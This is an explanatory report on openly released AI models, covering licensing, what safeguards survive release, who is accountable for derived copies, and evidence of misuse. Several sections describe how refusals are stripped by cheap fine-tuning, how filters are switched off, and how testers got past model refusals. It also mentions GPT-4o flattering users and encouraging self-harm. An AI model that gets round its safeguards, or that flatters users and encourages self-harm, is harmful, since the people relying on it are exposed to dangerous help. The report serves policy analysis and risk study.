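# Openly released AI models: who may obtain and change them, what safeguards they lack, and who answers for what is built on them

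## What is released, and which controls end with the release

An openly released AI model is a set of files that its developer has published for anyone to download, run and change. Most people instead use AI by sending requests to a service such as ChatGPT or Claude, and the model never leaves the company's own computers. Meta, the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have openly released models, and OpenAI and Google have released some alongside their paid services.

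Developers lose control of a model once they publish it. Legislators, courts and the developers themselves have not settled who may lawfully obtain and alter it, which safeguards still work after publication, or who is responsible for what other people build from it.

### What is in the files

The core of an AI system is the trained model and the code needed to run it. Most of this consists of weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Training starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them a little at a time until the model's output fits the examples in the training data. To respond to a request, the code uses the weights to generate text, images or computer code.

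Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Its files take up about 1.56 terabytes, more than a typical laptop can store, and Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, lists 64 or more specialised chips in its set-up for running it. Tom's Hardware reports in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* that Mozilla considers Kimi K3 open, but says most people with a copy could not run it. Smaller models need far less hardware. One version of Inkling-Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, fits on a single data-centre chip.

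Making a model also takes training code and training data, which aren't needed to run it. Developers differ in how much they publish. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers can use it only through a service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the developer withholds the rest. Its licence, which sets the terms for using, changing and sharing the model, may still prohibit certain uses, as Meta's does for its Llama models.

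Open-source AI is a stricter category. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. A system meets it only if anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. Those freedoms are worth little to someone who lacks the materials, so the developer must also supply:

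- the weights and other settings;
- the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data;
- "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The developer does not have to release the data itself. If it cannot share some of the data, it must describe where that data came from and how it selected, labelled and filtered it. It must also list where to get any data that others can download or buy.

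Few well-known models come close to qualifying as open-source AI. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases up to September 2026, none of which supplied the required information about training data. Apertus, which a Swiss consortium released in September 2025, is one of the few large language models to come with its data and code as well as its weights. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) notes that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report carry a licence the organisation has approved, but that this does not make them open-source AI. Someone who has only the weights can run and alter the model but cannot check what data it was trained on.

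### The controls a closed developer has

The developer of a closed model stands between the model and every user. Most of its controls depend on that position.

| Control | What the closed developer does | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Runs separate programs that read requests and answers and block harmful ones | Ends: whoever runs the model can leave the programs out |
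| Monitoring | Searches the use of its service for signs of misuse | Ends for copies on private machines |
| Account bans | Checks who its customers are and shuts out those who break the rules | Ends: running a copy takes no account |
| Updates | Repairs a fault once, for all users | Survives in part: the developer can publish a better version, but nobody has to adopt it |
| Withdrawal | Switches the model off | Ends for every copy that someone has already downloaded |

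Some of these controls are only partly lost. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, acknowledges in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that users can trivially disable a content filter published alongside the weights. It still thinks such filters are worth publishing because they prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated users and give companies a ready-made component for their own products. Some monitoring can also continue, because many people run open-weight models through hosting companies, which know what models their customers are using. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with these hosts. That would not cover people who run models on their own machines, as a determined misuser presumably would.

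### Refusal training and fine-tuning

All five controls are outside the model. The only safeguards that come with the file are those that training has put into the weights, and the main one is refusal training.

A model learns most of what it knows in a long first stage of training on enormous quantities of text, some of it harmful. Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a smaller set of examples. A bank might fine-tune a model on its own documents, or a university might do so to improve a model's Thai. Refusal training works in much the same way, with examples that teach the model to decline harmful requests. It changes the weights, so everyone who downloads them also gets the effects of the refusal training. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, but they have to do so before they train the model.

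Refusal training changes what a model does with its knowledge but leaves most of the knowledge in place, and anyone who holds the weights can reverse the change with more fine-tuning. AISI found that a few dozen training examples and some minutes of work defeated even the fine-tuning methods designed to withstand tampering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Fine-tuning for innocent purposes can also weaken refusals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues think enough further training will undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is tamper resistance, which means making the safeguards slow and expensive enough to remove to deter most people.

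Users also find wordings that get past the refusals of closed models, and some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, which customers can use to remove refusals. Unlike the developer of an open model, the developer of a closed model can notice this and respond.

Some recent open-weight models do little to prevent misuse, even without modification. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes AISI's tests of two of them on hacking tasks. Safeguards barely hindered the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers easily got past its refusals. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's counterpart, likewise found that the other model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, would help develop software attacks. CAISI added that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust those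 are.

### Why a release is permanent

A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer recall the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model of August 2025, which was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. A developer can still take down the download page, and AISI thinks this is worth doing because it slows the spread, as does offering a safer replacement. But anyone who already has a copy can pass it on.

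A developer makes the decision to release a model only once, based on what it knows at the time. If someone later finds an easier way to strip the safeguards, or a dangerous use that the developer never tested for, the developer will have already released the model.

Permanence also has benefits. AISI says open weights give users a dependable base that no provider can alter or discontinue. Scientists need the same model to repeat an experiment, and this is difficult to do when companies regularly retire their closed models.

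### The benefits, and the idea of marginal risk

Access to the weights also lets outside researchers and journalists examine a model without the developer's permission, and much research into how models work inside is impossible without it. Hospitals and banks can keep confidential data on their own machines. Running costs are often lower. AISI estimated that one run of a long hacking test cost about $85 with either of two closed models from Anthropic, compared with $46 for the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Open weights also spread power, since a company that can adapt a model decides for itself what the model should and should not do.

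Kapoor and colleagues support most of these claims, with qualifications. Research on bias, for example, often needs the training data, which open-weight developers seldom publish. Competition improves among companies that build products on models, but much less among those that train them, because training is expensive. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the computing alone for Meta's Llama 2 series would cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices.

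A release has benefits, but people can also do harm with a model that nobody supervises. The paper's main contribution on these harms is the idea of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. For example, an open-weight model that gives accurate information about a dangerous virus adds little risk if people can find the same information through a web search.

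To measure marginal risk, an analyst first identifies the threat and the people likely to carry it out, then establishes how large the danger already is and what defences exist. The analyst next assesses what the open model adds, judges how easily society could build new defences, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They noted that the gaps did not make those studies wrong, but left them insufficient to show an added risk.

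Their own two trial analyses reached different conclusions. They judged the marginal risk from automated searching for software flaws to be low, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Photo-editing software had made such images possible for years, but a fine-tuned open-weight model let unskilled people produce them on an ordinary laptop, and defences looked hard to build.

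The 25 authors included staff of Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla AI, which have a stake in open release, though the finding on sexual images does not help the case for it. They acknowledge that their method does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot count risks that nobody has thought of. The result also depends on what an open model is compared with. A capable open-weight model may add a great deal of risk compared with a web search, but rather little compared with an equally capable closed model whose safeguards sometimes fail.

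### How far open-weight models trail

The low rating for software flaws dates from February 2024 and rested on an assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Models have since become far better at hacking, so it is important to know how soon an ability that appears in a closed model also appears in one that anyone can download.

In July 2026, AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding, for each open-weight model, the earlier closed model that performed about as well. The best open-weight model on its tests trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

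The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, which range in difficulty from what a technically minded novice could manage to expert level. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on them as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. CAISI also found the two models comparable in its own assessment. The upper figure comes from simulated networks that a model must break into from start to finish without help. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that its 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far there as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI puts less weight on this result because it has fewer such networks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underrated them.

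Measuring an open model's lag in months can understate the gap in ability when the best closed models improve suddenly, as they did in April 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 that summer on "The Last Ones", a simulated cyberattack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it access. The simulation has no active defenders, so the result does not apply to well-guarded networks.

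It is unclear whether the lag is still shrinking. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, put the lag in cyber ability at six to seven months, using a different index and a newer model, GLM-5.3. The lag is shorter for general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released in November and 93 days behind by 3 December. He compares only public releases, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

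A short lag between closed and open models makes the arguments for and against open release more urgent. AISI treats the lag as time to prepare, because while an ability exists only in closed models, their developers can watch for misuse, and defenders with access can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same ability without safeguards. Four months' warning does little for a hospital that needs a year to replace old software. But the shorter the lag, the more useful an open-weight model is to that hospital, which may be unable to send its data to an outside service or pay for the best closed model. A short lag also means that holding back a release would keep the ability scarce for less time, a point that became central in the American debate over Kimi K3.

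## Meta's Llama and later licences: who may use a model and what a licence can enforce

Meta announced its first Llama model on 24 February 2023. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. The licence prohibited commercial use. On 3 March someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies spread through online AI communities.

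Meta tried to stop the weights from spreading. On 6 March it asked Hugging Face, the main site for publishing and downloading models, to remove copies. Two weeks later it filed a copyright complaint with the code-sharing site GitHub about a script that downloaded them from elsewhere. Both sites complied, but it was too late to recall the weights.

Meta stopped approving users one by one when it released Llama 2 in July 2023. Almost anyone who accepted a "community licence" could obtain the weights and build commercial products with them. Meta kept this arrangement through Llama 4, the last of the family, released in April 2025.

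### What the Llama licence permits and forbids

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) lets people use, copy, change and distribute the model free of charge, and they own the changes they make. Anyone who distributes Llama 4, or a product that contains it, must include a copy of the licence and prominently display the words "Built with Llama". If someone uses Llama 4 or its output to train another model and distributes that model, its name must begin with "Llama". Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* counts the first few sentences of a blog post as prominent, for example, but not a footnote to a four-page article.

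The best-known term requires a company to get a separate licence, which Meta can refuse, if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the model came out. Fortune (2023) reported the clause on the day Llama 2 launched and described it as a move to lock out rivals. The count includes all the products of the company and its affiliates, whether or not they use Llama. It is set at each version's release date, so a start-up that later grows past 700 million users keeps its rights to the version it already has.

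Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which is part of the licence, forbids many uses. Many of these are crimes, such as fraud, terrorism and the exploitation of children. Others are legal in most countries, such as military use and the operation of critical infrastructure. An electricity company may not manage a city's grid with Llama, for example, though it may use the model for unrelated work. The policy also forbids deliberately removing safety measures, so anyone who fine-tunes away Llama 4's refusals on purpose is in breach. Meta considers exceptions on request, including from government agencies.

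The same document withholds the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. The exclusion applies to both Llama 4 models that Meta released, since both are multimodal. It does not cover end users, so a company based outside the EU may build a product on Llama 4 and sell it to European customers. Such a company may also have staff in its EU offices do the work.

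In July 2026 Meta renamed the service through which customers use models on Meta's own computers and removed the 700-million-user restriction and the EU prohibition from the service's terms, according to ConductAtlas' *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026), an entry in a tracker of companies' terms. Those terms do not govern the weights that people download.

### Permissive, behavioural and commercial licences

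Meta's licence limits what the model may be used for and how large the organisations using it may be. Other developers impose only one of these limits, or neither.

| Licence | Main conditions | Whom it excludes | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive (MIT, Apache 2.0) | Keep the copyright and licence notices | Nobody | Anyone can look for the notices in a published copy; there are no limits on use to check |
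| Behavioural (RAIL licences, Meta's acceptable-use policy) | Avoid the listed uses and, in most cases, pass the list on | People who want the model for a listed use | Nobody as a matter of routine, because the use happens on private machines |
| Commercial (Kimi K3, Llama's 700-million-user clause) | Make a separate agreement, or display the model's name, above a certain size | Large companies that have no agreement | The developer, from public offers and business figures |

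Permissive licences come from ordinary software. OpenAI chose one, Apache 2.0, for its gpt-oss models, so anyone may change them and sell the result. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that Apache 2.0 is incompatible with added restrictions on use, because it grants broad rights without such conditions and already contains a complete list of the conditions for passing the software on.

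The Swiss developers of Apertus try to get round this by controlling the download. They release the weights under Apache 2.0 but put them behind a gate that records each person's agreement to an acceptable-use policy, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026). Someone who gets the files from a colleague bypasses the gate, and so has full Apache 2.0 rights without having agreed to the policy.

Behavioural licences list forbidden uses in the licence itself. The best-known family is the Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL, which the BigScience research project used in 2022 for its language model BLOOM. They prohibit uses such as surveillance and disinformation, and people who modify the model generally have to pass the prohibitions on. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) describes them as useful for stating what a developer expects of users but too weak to control harm by themselves.

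Moonshot AI's licences are the clearest commercial example. In July 2025, the company licensed Kimi K2 under the MIT licence with one added duty, that commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue display the name "Kimi K2". The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page keeps that duty under the new name and adds a stricter one for companies that sell access to models. If such a company and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any 12 months, it must reach an agreement with Moonshot AI before using Kimi K3 commercially. That total includes revenue unrelated to AI.

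Neither duty applies to purely internal use or to use through Moonshot AI's own products or its certified partners. A company that builds the model into a feature of its own product doesn't count as selling access. The newsletter Interconnected called the $20 million threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. In practice, the clause limits hosting of Kimi K3 to Moonshot AI and companies that have an agreement with it. The licence has no list of forbidden uses and requires only that users obey the law.

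Licence terms can vary within a model family. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), an interpretability paper that used several open-weight models, therefore lists the terms for each. Three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 were released under Apache 2.0, but a smaller one had a research licence that rules out commercial use. Google's Gemma 2 had permissively licensed code but restricted weights.

The trend in licensing is also unclear. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that downloads on Hugging Face were moving from licences without use limits to licences with acceptable-use policies. Some large developers have since chosen licences without use limits. The personal site veda.ng lists Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 and DeepSeek's models since R1 under MIT. Much of the industry modelled its licences on Llama's in 2023, but Llama's terms now look rather restrictive beside those of its Chinese competitors.

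### Copyright, contract and the problem of finding out

A developer who wants to enforce any of these licences can rely on copyright or on contract.

Copyright would be the stronger basis. If it covers weights, nobody may copy them without permission, which the licence grants. The developer can then sue for infringement anyone who breaks the terms, or who got the file from a leak and never saw any terms. But copyright protects what people create, and weights are the output of an automated calculation. A developer can argue that its staff made creative choices in selecting the data and designing the training. The opposing argument is that those choices shaped the process and nobody wrote the numbers. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* reports that there is no settled consensus on how even ordinary open-source principles apply to weights. The takedowns of March 2023 don't help much here,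 because websites tend to comply with copyright complaints to avoid liability, and no judge had to decide whether Meta owned a copyright in the first Llama.

A licence can be enforced as a contract even if copyright does not protect the model, but a contract binds only the people who accept it. People who downloaded the first Llama through the 4chan link had made no agreement with Meta. Under the Llama 4 licence, a person accepts by clicking "I Accept" or by using or distributing the model. A click leaves a record, but acceptance by use is harder to prove against someone who downloaded a copy from a third party, because courts generally ask whether the person had reasonable notice of the terms. Meta requires everyone who redistributes Llama to include the licence, which would give that notice, but if someone re-uploads the weights without it, the next user sees no terms.

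Even where a contract clearly exists, the developer has to discover the breach. Meta says in its FAQ that it cannot see what people enter into a downloaded Llama model, or what the model produces, unless they send it to Meta or publish it. The acceptable-use policy gives an email address for reporting violations. If a report is right, Meta can end the licence, which obliges the user to delete the model, and can sue in the courts of California.

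Licence terms mean little to some users. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the Academy of Military Science, a research body of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted a Llama 2 model into a chatbot for military use. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and contrary to its policy, and it played down the importance of a single, outdated model. The evidence came from a paper the researchers had published themselves, without which Meta would have had no obvious way of knowing. Even with that evidence, a Californian judgment would probably have had little effect on a military institute in Beijing. Meta had set the ban on military use itself and could waive it for whomever it chose, and a few days later it announced that it would make Llama available to American defence agencies and their contractors.

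Commercial clauses are easier to enforce because the companies they cover advertise their services. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted on the day the weights came out that seven providers were already offering Kimi K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot AI's own price. Moonshot AI could use that public list to ask each provider for an agreement. These businesses can be found, and they have money and customers to lose in a lawsuit. A licence is therefore better at protecting a developer's income than at preventing misuse, because the people most likely to misuse a model have strong reason to hide.

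### How use restrictions disappear from modified copies

Many people who break a licence have probably downloaded a modified copy of a model whose page didn't mention the original terms. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how often modified copies omit those terms. They collected the records of 2,142,823 public models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified about 1.03 million links between a model and the parent it was made from by fine-tuning, merging, compression or a similar method.

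They then found 1,916 models that had no parent and whose licence restricted harmful uses. These models had 133,812 descendants within ten steps. A program checked each model's licence text for such restrictions. On a test set of 200 licences that a person and a language model had both labelled, 96 per cent of the licences the program flagged did contain restrictions, and it flagged 91 per cent of the licences that contained them.

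Visible restrictions faded with a half-life of 1.31 rounds of modification. At that rate, about 35 per cent would remain after two rounds and 12 per cent after four. The Llama, Mistral and Qwen families all showed substantial losses. A fine-tuned model mostly keeps the original's abilities in its weights, but the licence terms appear on its new page only if the uploader puts them there.

Xu and colleagues also measured the share of descendants whose restrictions an outsider could determine from public information. A model failed if it or one of its ancestors had no usable licence information, or if it merged models with conflicting licences without explaining the conflict. Only 38 per cent passed after one step. The share rose above half at some points between steps two and four, then fell to 26 per cent at step six and 9 per cent at step seven. They call step seven the "governance horizon"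 because it is the first step at which the share is 20 per cent or less.

That headline number depends on the cut-off, and at 40 per cent the horizon is a single step. The single step probably matters more, because *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that models modified two or more times accounted for only 7 per cent of downloads. Far more people use a copy one step from the original than one seven steps away, and the public record is already inadequate for most models at one step.

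For comparison, Xu and colleagues looked at PyPI, the main package library for the programming language Python, where each package lists the others it needs in a form that software can read. They started from packages under the GPL, a licence that requires derived software to carry the same terms, and scored the licences of the packages that depended on them from 0 for permissive to 1 for strict. The average fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 up to step five. They conclude that machine-readable links help preserve licence terms. The contrast is suggestive, but the two curves aren't directly comparable, because the PyPI figures measure how strict the licences are, while the horizon measures whether anyone can tell what they are.

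The study is also limited to one website at one moment, and it leaves out repositories with restricted access, where users are most likely to have agreed to terms explicitly. It measures only what people can see, and a restriction that has vanished from a model's page may still be legally binding. If copyright covers weights, a company could infringe it by relying in good faith on a page that wrongly lists the licence as MIT. If only contract applies, the company is probably safe, and the original developer has lost control of the model.

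Licence restrictions are also lost when models are built into applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* found that 35.5 per cent of the steps from a model to an application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. Even the minimal duties of permissive licences often go unmet. Yuskeselieva, in *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*, cites a February 2026 audit by Jewitt and colleagues in which 95.8 per cent of models with a permissive label lacked the required licence text.

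Developers sometimes leave out inherited restrictions when they first release a model. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined speech models for Central Kurdish that developers had built from weights closed to commercial use and audiobooks whose permissions ruled out derivatives. Neither the model's page nor the dataset's page mentioned these limits, so a programmer hoping to build a product would have had to trace them alone.

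Xu and colleagues simulated what Hugging Face could do about missing licences. Automatically copying terms from a model's ancestors barely changed the horizon when applied to half of the models without a licence, largely because many of them had no ancestor with clear terms. Requiring a licence declaration, with restrictive terms as the default when the ancestors' terms didn't settle the matter, worked better. The average horizon rose to 8.5 steps when this rule applied to half of the models without a licence, and to almost 20 when it applied to three-quarters.

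The simulation assumes that people would declare the right licence, but there is reason to doubt this. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application. In 91,067 of them, a definite licence label appeared even though the licence of something earlier in the chain was unknown. A compulsory licence field could easily produce more such labels. The paper advises developers who need their terms obeyed to add a contract or a gated download.

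### Cursor's Composer 2

The dispute over Composer 2 was about a much simpler duty, to credit the model underneath a commercial product. Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 as its own coding model. A developer soon found evidence that Cursor had built it from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 without disclosing this at launch, as Tech Newsday reported in *Cursor's Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* (2026). Cursor confirmed it. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing and Cursor's own training for the rest, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026).

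That share made no difference under the licence, because Kimi K2.5's display clause, like Kimi K2's, covers "any derivative works" and sets no minimum for how much of the original must remain. A company whose product exceeded the clause's user or revenue threshold had to show the model's name prominently in that product. On the wording alone, such a company could not comply by admitting that it had used the model after someone else had found out.

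Moonshot AI publicly congratulated Cursor rather than complaining. In a statement that Willison reproduced, it said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. A developer can agree different terms with a particular customer, but Moonshot AI did not say in the statement whether this agreement replaced the duty to display the name, so nobody outside the companies could tell whether Cursor had broken the licence. Users who wanted to know what they were paying for had no claim under the licence, because the duty was owed to Moonshot AI.

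Cursor also built its next model, Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5. Under the later Kimi K3 licence, a company in the same position might not have to display the model's name, because the exemption for certified partners also covers that requirement.

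## Stable Diffusion and the spread of copies with safeguards removed

Stable Diffusion, which turns a written description into a picture, was one of the first powerful image models that anyone could download. The London company Stability AI released it in August 2022 with researchers in Munich and the American company Runway. Its files took up about four gigabytes, and a gaming computer with a good graphics card could run it. OpenAI's competing model, DALL-E 2, ran only on OpenAI's servers, where the company could refuse a request or close an account.

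Stable Diffusion's licence, one of the RAIL family of licences that restrict how a model may be used, prohibited any exploitation of children. The model had no refusal training. Its main technical safeguard was a filter, a separate program that examined each finished picture and blanked it out if it looked sexual. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando et al., 2022) found that the filter ignored violence. Anyone who ran the model at home could also turn the filter off, because the weights worked just as well without it.

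That November, Stability AI tried a deeper safeguard by filtering most of the sexual images out of the training data for version 2.0. Many users disliked the results and stayed with version 1.5, which they already had.

### Abuse images made with AI

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to get them taken down, began monitoring AI-made images in early 2023. That October it reported on one dark-web forum where users had posted more than 20,000 AI images in a month. Its analysts assessed the 11,108 that looked most likely to be criminal and judged 2,978 illegal in the UK.

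The IWF's later figures cover all the realistic AI-made material its analysts assessed, from any source.

| Period | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | about 4,500 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | not included in the count |

The 2024 figure for still images is an estimate. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) counts 8,029 images and videos in 2025, 14 per cent more than the year before, which implies about 7,000 in 2024. Nearly all of those were stills, since The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026) reports that the IWF found only 13 videos that year. About 65 per cent of the 2025 videos fell into the most severe category in UK law.

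The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) compares the latest six months with the whole of 2025, when still images fell by about a third and videos went from almost none to thousands. Even so, at the pace of early 2026, the IWF would find about 80 per cent more still images in a full year than it did in 2024.

These counts also depend on where analysts looked and what the public reported. AI-made material is still a small part of the Internet Watch Foundation's work. In 2025 the foundation received 491 reports that contained realistic AI material, up from 193 in 2024, according to its *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). It confirmed more than 311,000 reports of abuse material of all kinds that year, so fewer than one in 600 contained realistic AI material, although a single report can cover many images.

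Much of this material involves real children. According to a British government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders make images of children they know or of people who have already been abused, and use AI images to groom and blackmail children. By early October 2026, Report Remove, a British service that helps children block explicit images of themselves, had received 420 reports of images that the child believed were faked or manipulated, according to The Free Press Journal. It received 397 in all of 2025.

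The IWF's totals do not record which model made each image, so they do not measure how much of the harm comes from open release. But *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) cites the IWF's observation that offenders prefer open models because they run offline, where nobody can moderate or detect what they produce. The factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes offenders who fine-tune ordinary models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results to others. A web page found by the IWF is direct evidence that people have made and shared such models. It linked to modified models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

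Closed services have produced sexual images of children too. In January 2026 the social network X restricted its chatbot Grok after an outcry over reports that users could get it to sexualise pictures of women and children, according to The Independent. An open image model therefore adds less risk when closed services have poor safeguards, although X could change Grok for all its users at once.

Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to captioned images on the web. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that they had flagged 3,226 entries as suspected child abuse images, 1,008 of which outside organisations confirmed. These were a tiny fraction of the list, and the model might have been able to produce abuse images without them. But developers around the world were downloading a data set that included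 these images, which was a further violation of the children in them.

LAION, the German non-profit that compiled the list, withdrew it and published a cleaned version in August 2024, but this could not change the models that people had already trained and downloaded. The Stanford report recommended that, where feasible, websites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that had no added safety measures. Runway deleted version 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, when it stopped maintaining its page there, but other users uploaded their copies.

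### Text models without refusals

Removing refusals from an open-weight text model is cheap. In 2023, researchers spent less than $200 to cut the refusal rate of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights to about 1 per cent. People who make these altered copies often publish them, usually with "uncensored" or "abliterated" in the name. "Abliterated" combines "ablation", which means removing part of something, with "obliteration".

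In November 2025, Casper said a search of Hugging Face for either word would find about 7,000 models. By October 2026, the site listed more than 8,000 under "abliterated" alone, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Because the second figure covers only one of the two words, the number of such copies had grown by more than the difference between the figures.

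Both figures are rough. Uploaders often publish the same model in several sizes or compressed formats, and a search counts each one. The search also misses copies whose makers chose another name and models that accidentally lost some of their refusals during ordinary fine-tuning. Hugging Face had more than two million public models in October 2025, so Casper's 7,000 were about one in 300.

Someone who wants a model that never refuses needs only one good copy, though, and will probably find one. Peter Garraghan, the founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version, meaning one with its refusals removed. His claim is sweeping, his company sells protection against such problems, and the claim doesn't address how well the copies work. Removing refusals can make a model worse at other tasks, and it is harder to do with larger models.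 Running a copy of a very large model also requires the same expensive hardware as the original, unless someone offers the copy as a service.

### Misuse in tests and in real cases

The number of stripped copies shows that they are easy to get, but not who uses them or for what. Most of the evidence on terrorism comes from tests. In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, which works to counter terrorists' use of the internet, published a pilot test of 27 text models, 23 of them open-weight. The organisation asked the models for help with various kinds of terrorist activity and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Almost a third gave meaningful help, beyond what a competent person could have found with a search engine in a similar time. The models refused outright in 57 per cent of cases, and in another 15 per cent they warned or refused but then supplied the material.

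Two of the 27 models were publicly available copies from which third parties had removed the safety training. One complied with 89 per cent of the requests and the other with all of them. Among models that still had their safety training, it mattered less whether the weights were open. The two safest were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. Models complied with 17 per cent of requests that stated a harmful purpose, and with 42 per cent when the same requests were presented as research. An attacker who lies about their purpose may therefore get a good deal of help without using a copy that has had its safety training removed.

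The testers made each request once and did not argue with refusals, so a persistent user would probably get more. They covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on their list. Above all, they measured what models would provide, not whether people could carry out the instructions they received.

Tech Against Terrorism also records real incidents, which matter more than any test score. By July 2026 it had more than 30 cases in which people had used AI as an operational assistant in a plot or attack. The cases involved at least 11 different tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. But the total does not separate copies with safeguards removed from ordinary chatbots, and it does not show that the attacks would have failed without AI.

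Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin argued in 2026 that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do. They noted that terrorists tend to choose tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt. Tech Against Terrorism accepts most of their reasoning but thinks it makes models stripped of their safeguards more worrying, because a copy on a private computer has all of those qualities and no company can monitor it or cut it off. This is a good reason to expect terrorists to adopt such models, but it is not evidence that many already have.

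Mindgard's experiment with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, is also evidence from a test. CBS News reports that, in a week, a researcher got past the model's refusals through its instructions, without altering the weights, and obtained information about bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard alerted Moonshot AI but had not heard back by the time of the report. The experiment showed that the model would answer, though answers that look dangerous can still be wrong.

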